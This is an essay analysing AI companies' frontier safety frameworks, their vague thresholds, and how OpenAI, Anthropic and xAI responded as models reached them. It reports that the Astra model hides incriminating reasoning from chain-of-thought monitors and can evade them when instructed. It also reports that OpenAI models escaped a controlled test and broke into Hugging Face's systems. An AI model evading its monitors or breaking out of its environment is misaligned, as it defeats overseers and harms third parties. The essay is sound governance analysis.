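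The choice of rule also affects how large a trial a company has reason to run. If the model really adds 8 points, a trial with 50 people per group will produce an interval wholly above zero only about one time in five, while a trial with about 300 per group will do so four times in five. A company that has to respond only to such a result therefore has an incentive to run small trials, unless the threshold also sets a minimum trial size. If the company must instead rule out an increase of 5 points, it has a reason to pay for a larger trial, because the interval from a small one will be too wide.

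Companies have already adopted part of this. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it couldn't show that the model was sufficiently far below it. But that rule doesn't specify how large an increase the company has to rule out. The made-up trial rules out an increase of 25 points but not one of 5.

A threshold also needs to define the task and the population. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's biology threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. In the trial, 18 per cent of novices succeeded with the model. Someone who thinks a model "enables" novices only when most of them succeed would put this model below the threshold, even if the trial had included 10,000 people.

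### The company reads its own words

When a result is this unclear, someone at the company decides what the threshold means. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would resolve any unintended ambiguity, and Anthropic would try to clarify the text in the next update. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can decide without the group's participation, and makes the final decision to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's board can reverse that decision.

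A vague threshold weakens a commitment even if everyone is honest. People who have spent months on a model, and whose company will earn money by releasing it, are likely to find the reassuring interpretation of an unclear result more convincing. A threshold set in advance should guard against this bias, but if its wording is vague, the company still makes most of the decision later, when the pressure to release is strongest.

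Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calls version 2 a "trust us" document, because OpenAI's leadership can make whatever decision it wants and can also revise the framework. Stein-Perlman likewise expects OpenAI to do what its leadership wants. However, a company does not always interpret its thresholds in favour of release. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and so accepted stricter obligations, under a threshold that depends on the undefined word "many". But outsiders could not have worked out from the text that Astra would be the model to cross it.

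### Baselines that move

A change in the baseline can change the result even if the model and the wording stay the same. Suppose the developer repeats the trial two years later, when ordinary search engines return better AI-written answers. The group without the model now succeeds 15 per cent of the time, and the group with it still succeeds 18 per cent, so the measured uplift has fallen from 8 percentage points to 3.

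Fixing the baseline to a particular year prevents this in principle, but testers may struggle to recreate what was online then. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic compared full access to a model with the online resources of 2023, for attackers who started without specialised expertise but had funding and up to a year. It admitted in a footnote that this comparison was "hard to make in practice". Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons states no baseline, so readers can no longer hold the company to the 2023 comparison.

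A company can also make a threshold easier to stay under by choosing a later baseline year. OpenAI measures its High level for AI research against its researchers' productivity in 2024. Mowshowitz argues that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to that level when it published version 2 in April 2025. OpenAI had reason to choose a recent year, since it wanted to detect further acceleration, but the threshold therefore excludes any speed-up AI had already produced by 2024.

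### A precise alarm and a vague response

Even an exact capability threshold achieves little if almost any safeguard meets the requirement it triggers. Suppose two companies agree that their models are equally dangerous, but one company's filters stop 90 per cent of harmful requests and the other's stop 99 per cent. Ten times as many harmful requests get past the first company's filters, yet both companies could claim to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the standard OpenAI sets at its High level. Stein-Perlman observes that sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds necessary and sufficient at any level of danger, so the standard isn't specific to the High level.

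In an appendix to its framework, OpenAI lists safeguards it might use, such as training a model to refuse, monitoring users and checking their identities, along with ways to test each one, but says the list isn't definitive. Its process calls for an "efficacy threshold" for every safeguard it selects, so OpenAI may have numbers it hasn't published. Publishing them, or at least showing them to an auditor, would make the standard much easier to check.

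Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was more specific about whom the safeguards should stop. The security standard that Anthropic then applied to its more dangerous models required protection against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with resources similar to a state programme's. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security and related work to meet the standard. However, it set no pass mark for how well its filters had to resist attempts to get around them, arguing that a sensible one would depend on how well it monitored users and how quickly it fixed weaknesses.

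Stein-Perlman wants other companies to do as Anthropic did and name the attackers they expect to withstand. He also wants them to report that competent testers have tried a particular attack and failed. A company can do both without choosing an acceptable probability of disaster.

### When a rival goes first

Some frameworks also let a company lower its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI may do so if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" this. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

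OpenAI can also take competitors into account without meeting those conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. A rival's careless release could therefore affect the group's assessment without OpenAI announcing it.

Anthropic put its equivalent in a footnote to version 2.2. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that it would then add little to the overall risk. It promised that if it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain safer than the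 other developer.

Both companies' argument has merit, because strict filters stop few attackers when an equally capable model is available without filters. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced systems. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

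The argument holds only if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain as the company's own. Mowshowitz warns that a company could easily use the clause as an excuse when its competitor is well behind. He also sees a risk that two companies will each claim the other is the reckless one.

A made-up example shows how standards could then fall. Two companies each have safeguards that let through 1 per cent of harmful requests. Each sees its rival's failures in the news but not its rival's monitoring, so it believes the rival's rate is twice what it is. Company A thinks B lets through 2 per cent, so it relaxes its safeguards until they let through 1.9 per cent. Company B now thinks A lets through 3.8 per cent, and relaxes to 3.7. After one more turn each, A lets through 7.3 per cent and B 14.5 per cent. At every step, the company that relaxed its safeguards believed it was still the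 more careful of the two.

Real companies wouldn't lower their standards this mechanically, and OpenAI's condition about overall risk should stop the decline. But that condition also depends on the word "meaningfully", and each reduction looks small compared with the risk that the rival already seems to be creating. If everyone agreed on who was safer, standards would still fall, but only to just above those of the least careful company with a comparable model.

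Mowshowitz suggests tightening the clause to prevent false claims. OpenAI would have to name the other company and show that its own model was no more capable than the rival's, and its precautions would have to include all of the rival's and more, in the judgement of a trusted third party. *Responsible Scaling* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead suggests defining a risk threshold as an absolute amount of risk above a fixed baseline without AI, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. A rival's release could not raise that baseline, because the baseline excludes risk from all AI, including the rival's model.

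Critics disagree about whether the clause does more harm than good. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes the response of Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus also predicted a race to the bottom. Stein-Perlman doesn't trust OpenAI to stay safer than its rivals, but he thinks the clause is good on balance because OpenAI would have to share evidence and announce that it was lowering its safeguards.

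Stein-Perlman is right that an announced exception is better than a silent one. But the vague safeguard standard makes an announcement unlikely, because a company that can describe weaker safeguards as "sufficient" never needs to invoke the exception.

Anthropic replaced its footnote in February 2026 with an appendix on competitors. Previously, Anthropic set a high standard by default but might lower it if a rival was careless. Now it starts from what it expects to achieve alone and promises to do more in certain situations. These promises concern "highly capable" models, which are those that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with such a model, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can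 make a similarly strong argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. It will also make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the burden is comparable, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

Neither promise to delay applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation the old footnote addressed and probably the most likely one. Anthropic may then continue by arguing that it adds little to the existing risk. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must both approve the risk report. The report must explain how Anthropic compares with its competitors, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. These disclosures are useful, but they don't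 set a minimum standard of safety.

A company may slow down without a firm commitment to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This counts against the simplest prediction of a race to the bottom. However, Anthropic's policy leaves most such pauses to the company's discretion, so outsiders can learn little from it about when a pause will begin or end.

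### Which kinds of vagueness can flexibility justify?

Critics of vague frameworks want different improvements. Stein-Perlman mainly wants companies to specify how much assurance they require from their safeguards. Siméon Campos, who helped Stelling and colleagues score the twelve frameworks, comes from the risk management tradition and wants companies to start from a stated risk tolerance. Mowshowitz wants more numbers but doubts that numbers alone will protect anyone. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his review of the 2023 version, he called the thresholds for persuasion "far too vague" and asked how many people a model would have to persuade, and under what conditions. He also warned that a company could make the requirements worthless by optimising its models just to meet them.

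The companies' best defence of vague thresholds is that nobody can yet measure these capabilities well. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biology. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Good trials also need many people. In the made-up example, if the model gave no help, a company would need roughly 570 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of ruling out a 5-point increase.

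This is a good reason to leave the choice of test open and to combine several kinds of evidence, but not to leave out the size of the effect. A company can decide that a 5-point increase would matter before it has a quick way to measure one, and can apply its safeguards while it remains unsure. If it hasn't decided what size would matter, it can't determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, even with a better test.

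Companies can also reasonably worry about false precision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used a number to define a dramatic acceleration in AI research. Anthropic estimated that growth in computing power had multiplied effective training compute by 4.2 a year, better algorithms by 2.8, and improvements after training by 3, for a total of about 35. Two years of progress in one year would therefore multiply it by 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. But the 3 was an informal estimate, and using 2 instead would have given about 550.

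An exact number can still be a poor measure of danger. An early Anthropic threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently required a model to pass at least half of a set of tasks, where passing a task meant succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. IAPS objected that this was difficult to translate into a level of risk to society. Numbers like these should come with a range and an explanation of where they came from. Still, Anthropic's figure of 35 had an advantage over a phrase such as "dramatic acceleration", because readers could see which assumption was weak and argue about it.

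Fixed tests create another problem, because developers can train a model to pass them or design around them. When Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, it explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed often. These problems justify keeping test questions secret, replacing them as models improve, and allowing some room for judgement, provided that judgement can only add caution.

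Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required thorough testing of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a thorough test at other times. A capability threshold could work the same way, with a fixed result that always requires safeguards and a right for the company to apply them earlier. Under OpenAI's "holistic judgment", the company can be more cautious than a score requires, but it can also dismiss a worrying score.

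The last defence of vague thresholds is that outsiders penalise the companies that promise most. Anthropic had set itself a deadline, so it had to admit missing it by three days. A company that had promised only "regular" evaluations would have had nothing to admit, and would be harder to fine under a law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks. Anthropic concluded from its review that it needed more flexibility, and extended the interval between evaluations to six months because frequent deadlines had led to rushed work. The original interval was probably too short, and Anthropic changed it openly.

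A vaguer commitment can at least be more honest. In 2023, OpenAI promised that independent auditors would check its evaluation results, but Stein-Perlman says it ignored that promise. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI commits to outside testing only when it decides that a release warrants it, which he calls "weaker but more honest". But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of particular risks just as their systems approached them. The penalty for promising more explains why companies choose vague words, but it doesn't make those words more useful to the public. It is a better reason to hold every company to the same minimum than to accept vague commitments.

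A precise commitment can also be weak, because a company can set an exact standard that is easy to meet. Anthropic considered defining the safeguards for its most capable future models in a way that "made compliance easy to achieve", but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It had left those safeguards largely undefined, and it gave up its unconditional commitment before it had to meet them. It had specified its earlier safeguards in much more detail, which gave its staff something definite to build before a release, and it credits those requirements with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The difference in detail can't fully explain the different outcomes, because the later safeguards would also have been far more expensive, and perhaps impossible for one company to achieve alone.

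## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

Since 2025, models have reached company thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, or have come so close that the company couldn't tell whether they had. In each case, we can compare what the company had written with what it did, and ask whether an outsider could have checked the decision.

### Biology: treating a doubt as a crossing

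On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the protections as a precaution, though it had not concluded that the model had the ability. In July, OpenAI also took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates software for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

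Both companies were applying their rule that a model counts as over a threshold until they can show it is below. The rule suits a vague threshold because the company can apply its filters before anyone settles how much help is "meaningful". But the company still has to decide what evidence would show that a model is below the threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety of the model it released that September, describes four tests of whether Astra could solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI based the indicative threshold for each test on how well human experts did.

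| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests, and concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. On the hands-on knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or sidestepped another 16. OpenAI cautiously counts those 16 as successes, because a model that won't answer may still know the answer. Without them, Astra would have fallen well short of the threshold on that test. OpenAI also suspects that the hands-on test and the one on unpublished protocols are becoming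 too easy to be informative, and may retire both.

The threshold concerns how much more a novice can do with the model than with the tools of 2021, but these tests compare the model's own answers with those of specialists. Trials with novices in a real laboratory would come closer to measuring that difference, and OpenAI writes that such studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It wrote this nearly fourteen months after it first applied the High level as a precaution, and the judgement was still provisional.

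OpenAI was more willing to rule out the Critical level in biology. It used four tests of biological design and prediction, and Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all of them. Most scores were well below, such as 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75 on one test and 0.40 against 0.60 on another, so the conclusion is reasonable. But OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It based three of the four partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If the thresholds are uncertain, so is the finding that Astra is below them. The cautious choice would have been to treat Astra as Critical, which would have triggered OpenAI's promise to halt development.

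### The thresholds xAI dropped

xAI dealt with a crossing very differently. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained thresholds for cyberattack capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded them. When xAI published the final version of the framework in August, it had dropped them.

An outsider could compare the two versions and notice that xAI had dropped its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance gives people a reference point that makes any weakening of standards visible. The same is true of an explicit capability threshold. But xAI's thresholds were only in a draft, so dropping them didn't break a finalised commitment.

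xAI may have had a good reason, because measures of capability do go out of date. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used for the High level in cybersecurity once models scored too well for the results to mean much. But its written threshold remained in place, so a later model could still cross it. xAI could likewise have kept a threshold for cyberattacks, raised it, and explained why the old one was too low.

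### Astra reaches the Critical level

The first model to reach a threshold meant to halt development did so in cybersecurity. OpenAI had prepared for the level below that threshold, called High. In December 2025, it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

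On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and it published no results. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

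On 18 August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other jobs involving Astra were still on hold, but some Astra training and testing continued under the new rules. The new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered, and OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays".

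OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in a single post that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It initially restricted the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

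### What "halt" turned out to mean

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed down at considerable expense but never announced a complete halt. Whether it should have depends on how one reads that clause.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, interprets OpenAI's commitment for the Critical level as a promise to pause development once a model reached the threshold, to give the company time to work out further protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a weaker commitment to slow development of the model until the right safeguards are in place. OpenAI itself writes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that systems at the Critical level need safeguards that sufficiently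 minimize the risks during development. This sets a condition for continuing development but doesn't necessarily require a pause.

The framework supports both readings. OpenAI makes the promise to halt in the table of thresholds and calls for safeguards during development in the main text. The two are compatible if OpenAI halts only until it has written the standard, then resumes work with safeguards that meet it.

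OpenAI could easily end such a halt, because "specified" means it only has to write the standard down. It listed stricter controls on 7 August, the day the question arose, so it could argue that it met the condition that day. It could also argue that the clause applied only from the formal designation on 1 September, when it had already judged its safeguards sufficient, so the halt would have ended immediately. The second argument is weaker, because OpenAI usually treats a threshold as crossed when there is such doubt, and version 2 calls for "extreme caution" even with models that are only forecast to reach Critical.

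The 2023 version set a condition that was easier to check because it required a test result. OpenAI could develop a model further only if the model scored High or lower with its protections in place.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard. Version 2 refers readers to an appendix of safeguards for the High level, but not for the Critical level. Stelling and colleagues found that companies across the industry also tend to promise that they will develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance.

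The closest thing to a standard is in the announcement of 1 September. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking well-defended systems with Astra, and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes on its own. These requirements don't specify how often the safeguards may fail.

OpenAI reported that when testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of the filters and monitors around the model. The improvement is large, but without a pass mark, an outsider can't tell whether it is enough.

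One of the safeguards, OpenAI's monitoring of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), may also have become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often, and it disclosed both findings when it released the model. OpenAI has published only a summary of its report on the safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied on the full internal version, which contains details that could help attackers.

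In November, OpenAI set out its protections for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes training without an internet connection and a mechanism that stops a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor could test that 35-second limit, and a Critical standard could consist of similar limits. OpenAI published the limit almost eleven weeks after it released Astra.

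### Could anyone else have made the designation?

OpenAI published more evidence about Astra's abilities than about the standard for its safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra found previously unknown flaws in both a widely used browser and an operating system, and developed working attacks on them. Experts supervised the tests for safety but gave the model no ideas. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

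A browser and an operating system may not count as the "many" systems that the Critical threshold mentions, and Irregular's result casts some doubt on whether Astra can break into "hardened" ones. OpenAI could have used either point to argue that Astra was still at High. To its credit, it chose the stricter interpretation, but another company could have honestly reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

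Outsiders would struggle to repeat the assessment. OpenAI doesn't name the products Astra attacked, which is sensible while their makers may still be fixing the flaws. The released model refuses much of this work, so rerunning the public tests would require special access. Astra scored 100 per cent on one public test, but OpenAI warns that the model may have learned about some of the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a private version of the test from more recent flaws, and Astra still did much better on it than its predecessor did.

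OpenAI's staffing of these risk assessments is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle the different risks. The Safety Advisory Group advised on Astra's safeguards, but outsiders know less about who prepared the evidence.

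### A pause that no threshold required

A security incident, rather than OpenAI's framework, probably caused the two-week training pause, so the pause doesn't prove that the framework worked. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI mentioned both the incident and Astra's possible Critical status when it explained why it had slowed down. On 1 September, it wrote that after the Hugging Face incident it had paused certain training for two weeks to make its systems more secure.

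Other measures clearly followed from Astra's abilities. From 7 August, OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements and monitored the model whenever it used tools. The reason for the hold on the largest run is less clear. That run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI says it was waiting until it had raised the safety and security requirements for the training environment. Forlini reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

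Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, so the promise to halt did not apply to the models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test, and it believes they would have prevented the incident. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, version 2 requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The protection needed for a test is less clear. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor all training and testing in which models used tools.

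The incident is evidence against relying on capability thresholds alone. The models caused real harm before any release, at a level where OpenAI's framework allowed development to continue. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, since it now wants an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework.

### Anthropic declares a crossing before it observes one

The thresholds for AI research contain the most numbers, so they should be the easiest to check. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on "what we have observed from current models".

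Anthropic's policy allows this because an expected doubling of the normal rate of progress is enough. Outsiders can check such an expectation only by seeing the forecasts behind it or waiting to find out if it comes true.

METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

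Based on METR's figures, Anthropic could arguably have declared the threshold met from observation alone, because the rate of progress had roughly doubled and AI was the likely main cause. Anthropic could reply that METR measured well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns "aggregate capabilities", which also include messier work. METR's baseline period may also differ from the one Anthropic uses for its normal rate of progress. The threshold is met on either view, but if observation was enough, Anthropic may have crossed it some time before saying so.

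The public can't resolve this from METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up their own research, which is a fair concern because faster AI research is the danger the threshold is meant to address. METR saw the evidence, so there was an outside check, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of it.

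The declaration also affects Anthropic's promises about competitors, because its promises to delay development apply only to models that have crossed this threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of models it expects to build, so it is unclear whether any of its current models count.

### Has OpenAI passed its one-fifth threshold?

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had not reached even the High level for AI self-improvement. In one of the company's tests for this, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real problems in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. It succeeded on 32 of them (78 per cent), which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold.

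The written threshold compares the model to a mid-career research engineer, so someone reading only that might have expected a different result for a model that solves three-quarters of such problems. OpenAI points out that Astra still failed on some of the difficult problems, and that success at improving a small training run doesn't show that a model can design and operate a very large one. But the tests measure what the model can do on selected tasks, while the threshold concerns its effect on the company's research. To measure that effect directly, OpenAI would have to compare how much its researchers achieve with and without the model.

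The Critical level is defined by actual progress, which must reach five times the 2024 pace for several months. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text (here, OpenAI's own code) after the first and largest stage of training. METR used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown.

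The sevenfold speedup in the fall of pretraining loss is greater than the fivefold speedup at which OpenAI promised to halt, and it has lasted for more than several months. OpenAI would appear to have passed its threshold if pretraining loss were the agreed measure of progress, but it isn't, and there are good reasons to doubt that it should be. Pretraining loss could miss much of the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's example of a generational improvement, because OpenAI trained both models to reason through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also need not mean that useful abilities are improving seven times as fast.

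METR's comparison also starts from the average pace over four years, while OpenAI's threshold starts from the pace in 2024 alone. If progress in 2024 was faster than that average, it has sped up less than sevenfold since. OpenAI's threshold also requires that the model cause the improvement. If OpenAI's researchers found better methods themselves or used more computing power, progress could be fast enough to meet the threshold without the model having caused it. METR's figure is a strong reason for OpenAI to report where it stands, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has crossed the threshold.

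Even the length of the step from o1 to o3 depends on which dates are used. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. The step took about 14 weeks from the preview of o1 to the announcement of o3, 19 weeks between the full releases, or 31 weeks from the preview of o1 to the release of o3. One fifth of these is about three, four or six weeks. OpenAI's example of four weeks fits the two full releases, but OpenAI doesn't say which dates it used. A company that produced a new generation every five weeks would reach the threshold only if the step is measured from the preview of o1 to the release of o3.

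It is just as hard to say when a later model amounts to a new generation. The name of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggests that it began one, but how much it improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends on the test. Astra solved 99 per cent of the problems in a test of analysing software without its source code, compared with 69 per cent for Sol. On a test of predicting how changes to a virus's shell affect its assembly, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol scored 0.529.

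OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by measuring how much o3 improved on o1 across a fixed set of tasks, and reporting how long its newer models take to improve by the same amount. It would have to replace tasks as models mastered them and show that the replacements were comparable. It would also need to estimate how much of the gain came from AI rather than from its researchers and extra computing power. That estimate would be rough, but METR has already attempted one at Anthropic.

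## How can a developer state the risk it accepts?

OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release but did not publish how much remaining risk it was willing to accept. A developer could publish this in a risk appetite statement, which can take at least five forms. The same risk may exceed the limit in one form but be well within the limit in another. The table gives an invented example sentence for each form.

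| Form | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Forbidden scenario | "We will not release a model that enables someone without specialist training to black out a city." |
| Probability of a harm of a given size | "The chance that our models cause an event killing at least 1,000 people will stay below 1 in 10,000 a year." |
| Curve of frequency against deaths | "For every number N from 10 upwards, the yearly chance that our models cause an event killing at least N people will stay below 1 in 10 × N." |
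| Expected harm | "Our models will cause fewer than 0.1 deaths a year on average, including deaths from rare disasters." |
| Added risk | "Our models will raise the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people by less than 1 in 10,000, compared with the tools of 2021." |

### Scenarios, probabilities and curves

A forbidden scenario is the easiest form to understand, and a developer can write one even for harms that nobody knows how to measure, such as damage to public debate. But it contains no probability. Any capable model has some chance of helping to black out a city, so a company that took a ban on that scenario literally could not release any such model. In practice, it would release a model once a blackout seemed unlikely enough, and readers would have to guess what probability the company accepted.

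*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests describing the harm in words but putting a number on its probability. Its example allows at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is only illustrative, and it would be very lax as a real limit, because ten years at that rate would give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one attack (1 − 0.9^10). "Damage" is also vague, since it could mean anything from an hour's fault at one substation to a national blackout.

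A developer can also use scenarios to define tiers of risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert meeting organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes defining the highest tier by a full disaster scenario and the lower tiers by partial versions of it, with safeguards for each tier. The paper recommends scenarios only where numerical estimates are too uncertain to be useful.

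If a developer gives both a probability and a size of harm, readers know what counts as a disaster and how likely the developer will allow it to be. Aviation regulators write limits this way, but such a limit ignores harms below the chosen size and doesn't distinguish among those above it. A company could meet the limit in the table while causing an event that killed 900 people every year. The limit also treats an event that kills 1,000 people the same as one that kills ten million.

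A single limit also gives a company no reason to reduce the risk further once the risk is below it. Britain's nuclear industry addresses this by using two limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Safety engineers apply the ALARP principle to risks between two such limits, which means the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An AI company could use the same structure with its own figures.

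A curve sets a limit for disasters of every size. Engineers draw it on an F–N diagram, where F is the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people. The curve in the table allows a 1 in 100 chance a year of ten or more deaths, 1 in 10,000 of a thousand or more, and 1 in 10 million of a million or more. Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted chance to a tenth. A society that especially dreads large disasters can make the curve steeper, an option that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. If the limit were 100/N², for example, it would still be 1 in 10,000 for a thousand deaths, but 1 in 10 billion for a million deaths, a thousand times stricter than the curve in the table.

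The drawback is that the company must estimate the whole curve, including the largest disasters, for which it has the least evidence. A few points on the curve may be enough, though. Caputo and colleagues give a hypothetical grid in which an 85 per cent chance of minor harm is acceptable but 95 per cent is not, and a 1 per cent chance of serious harm is acceptable but 5 per cent is not.

### Averaging over disasters

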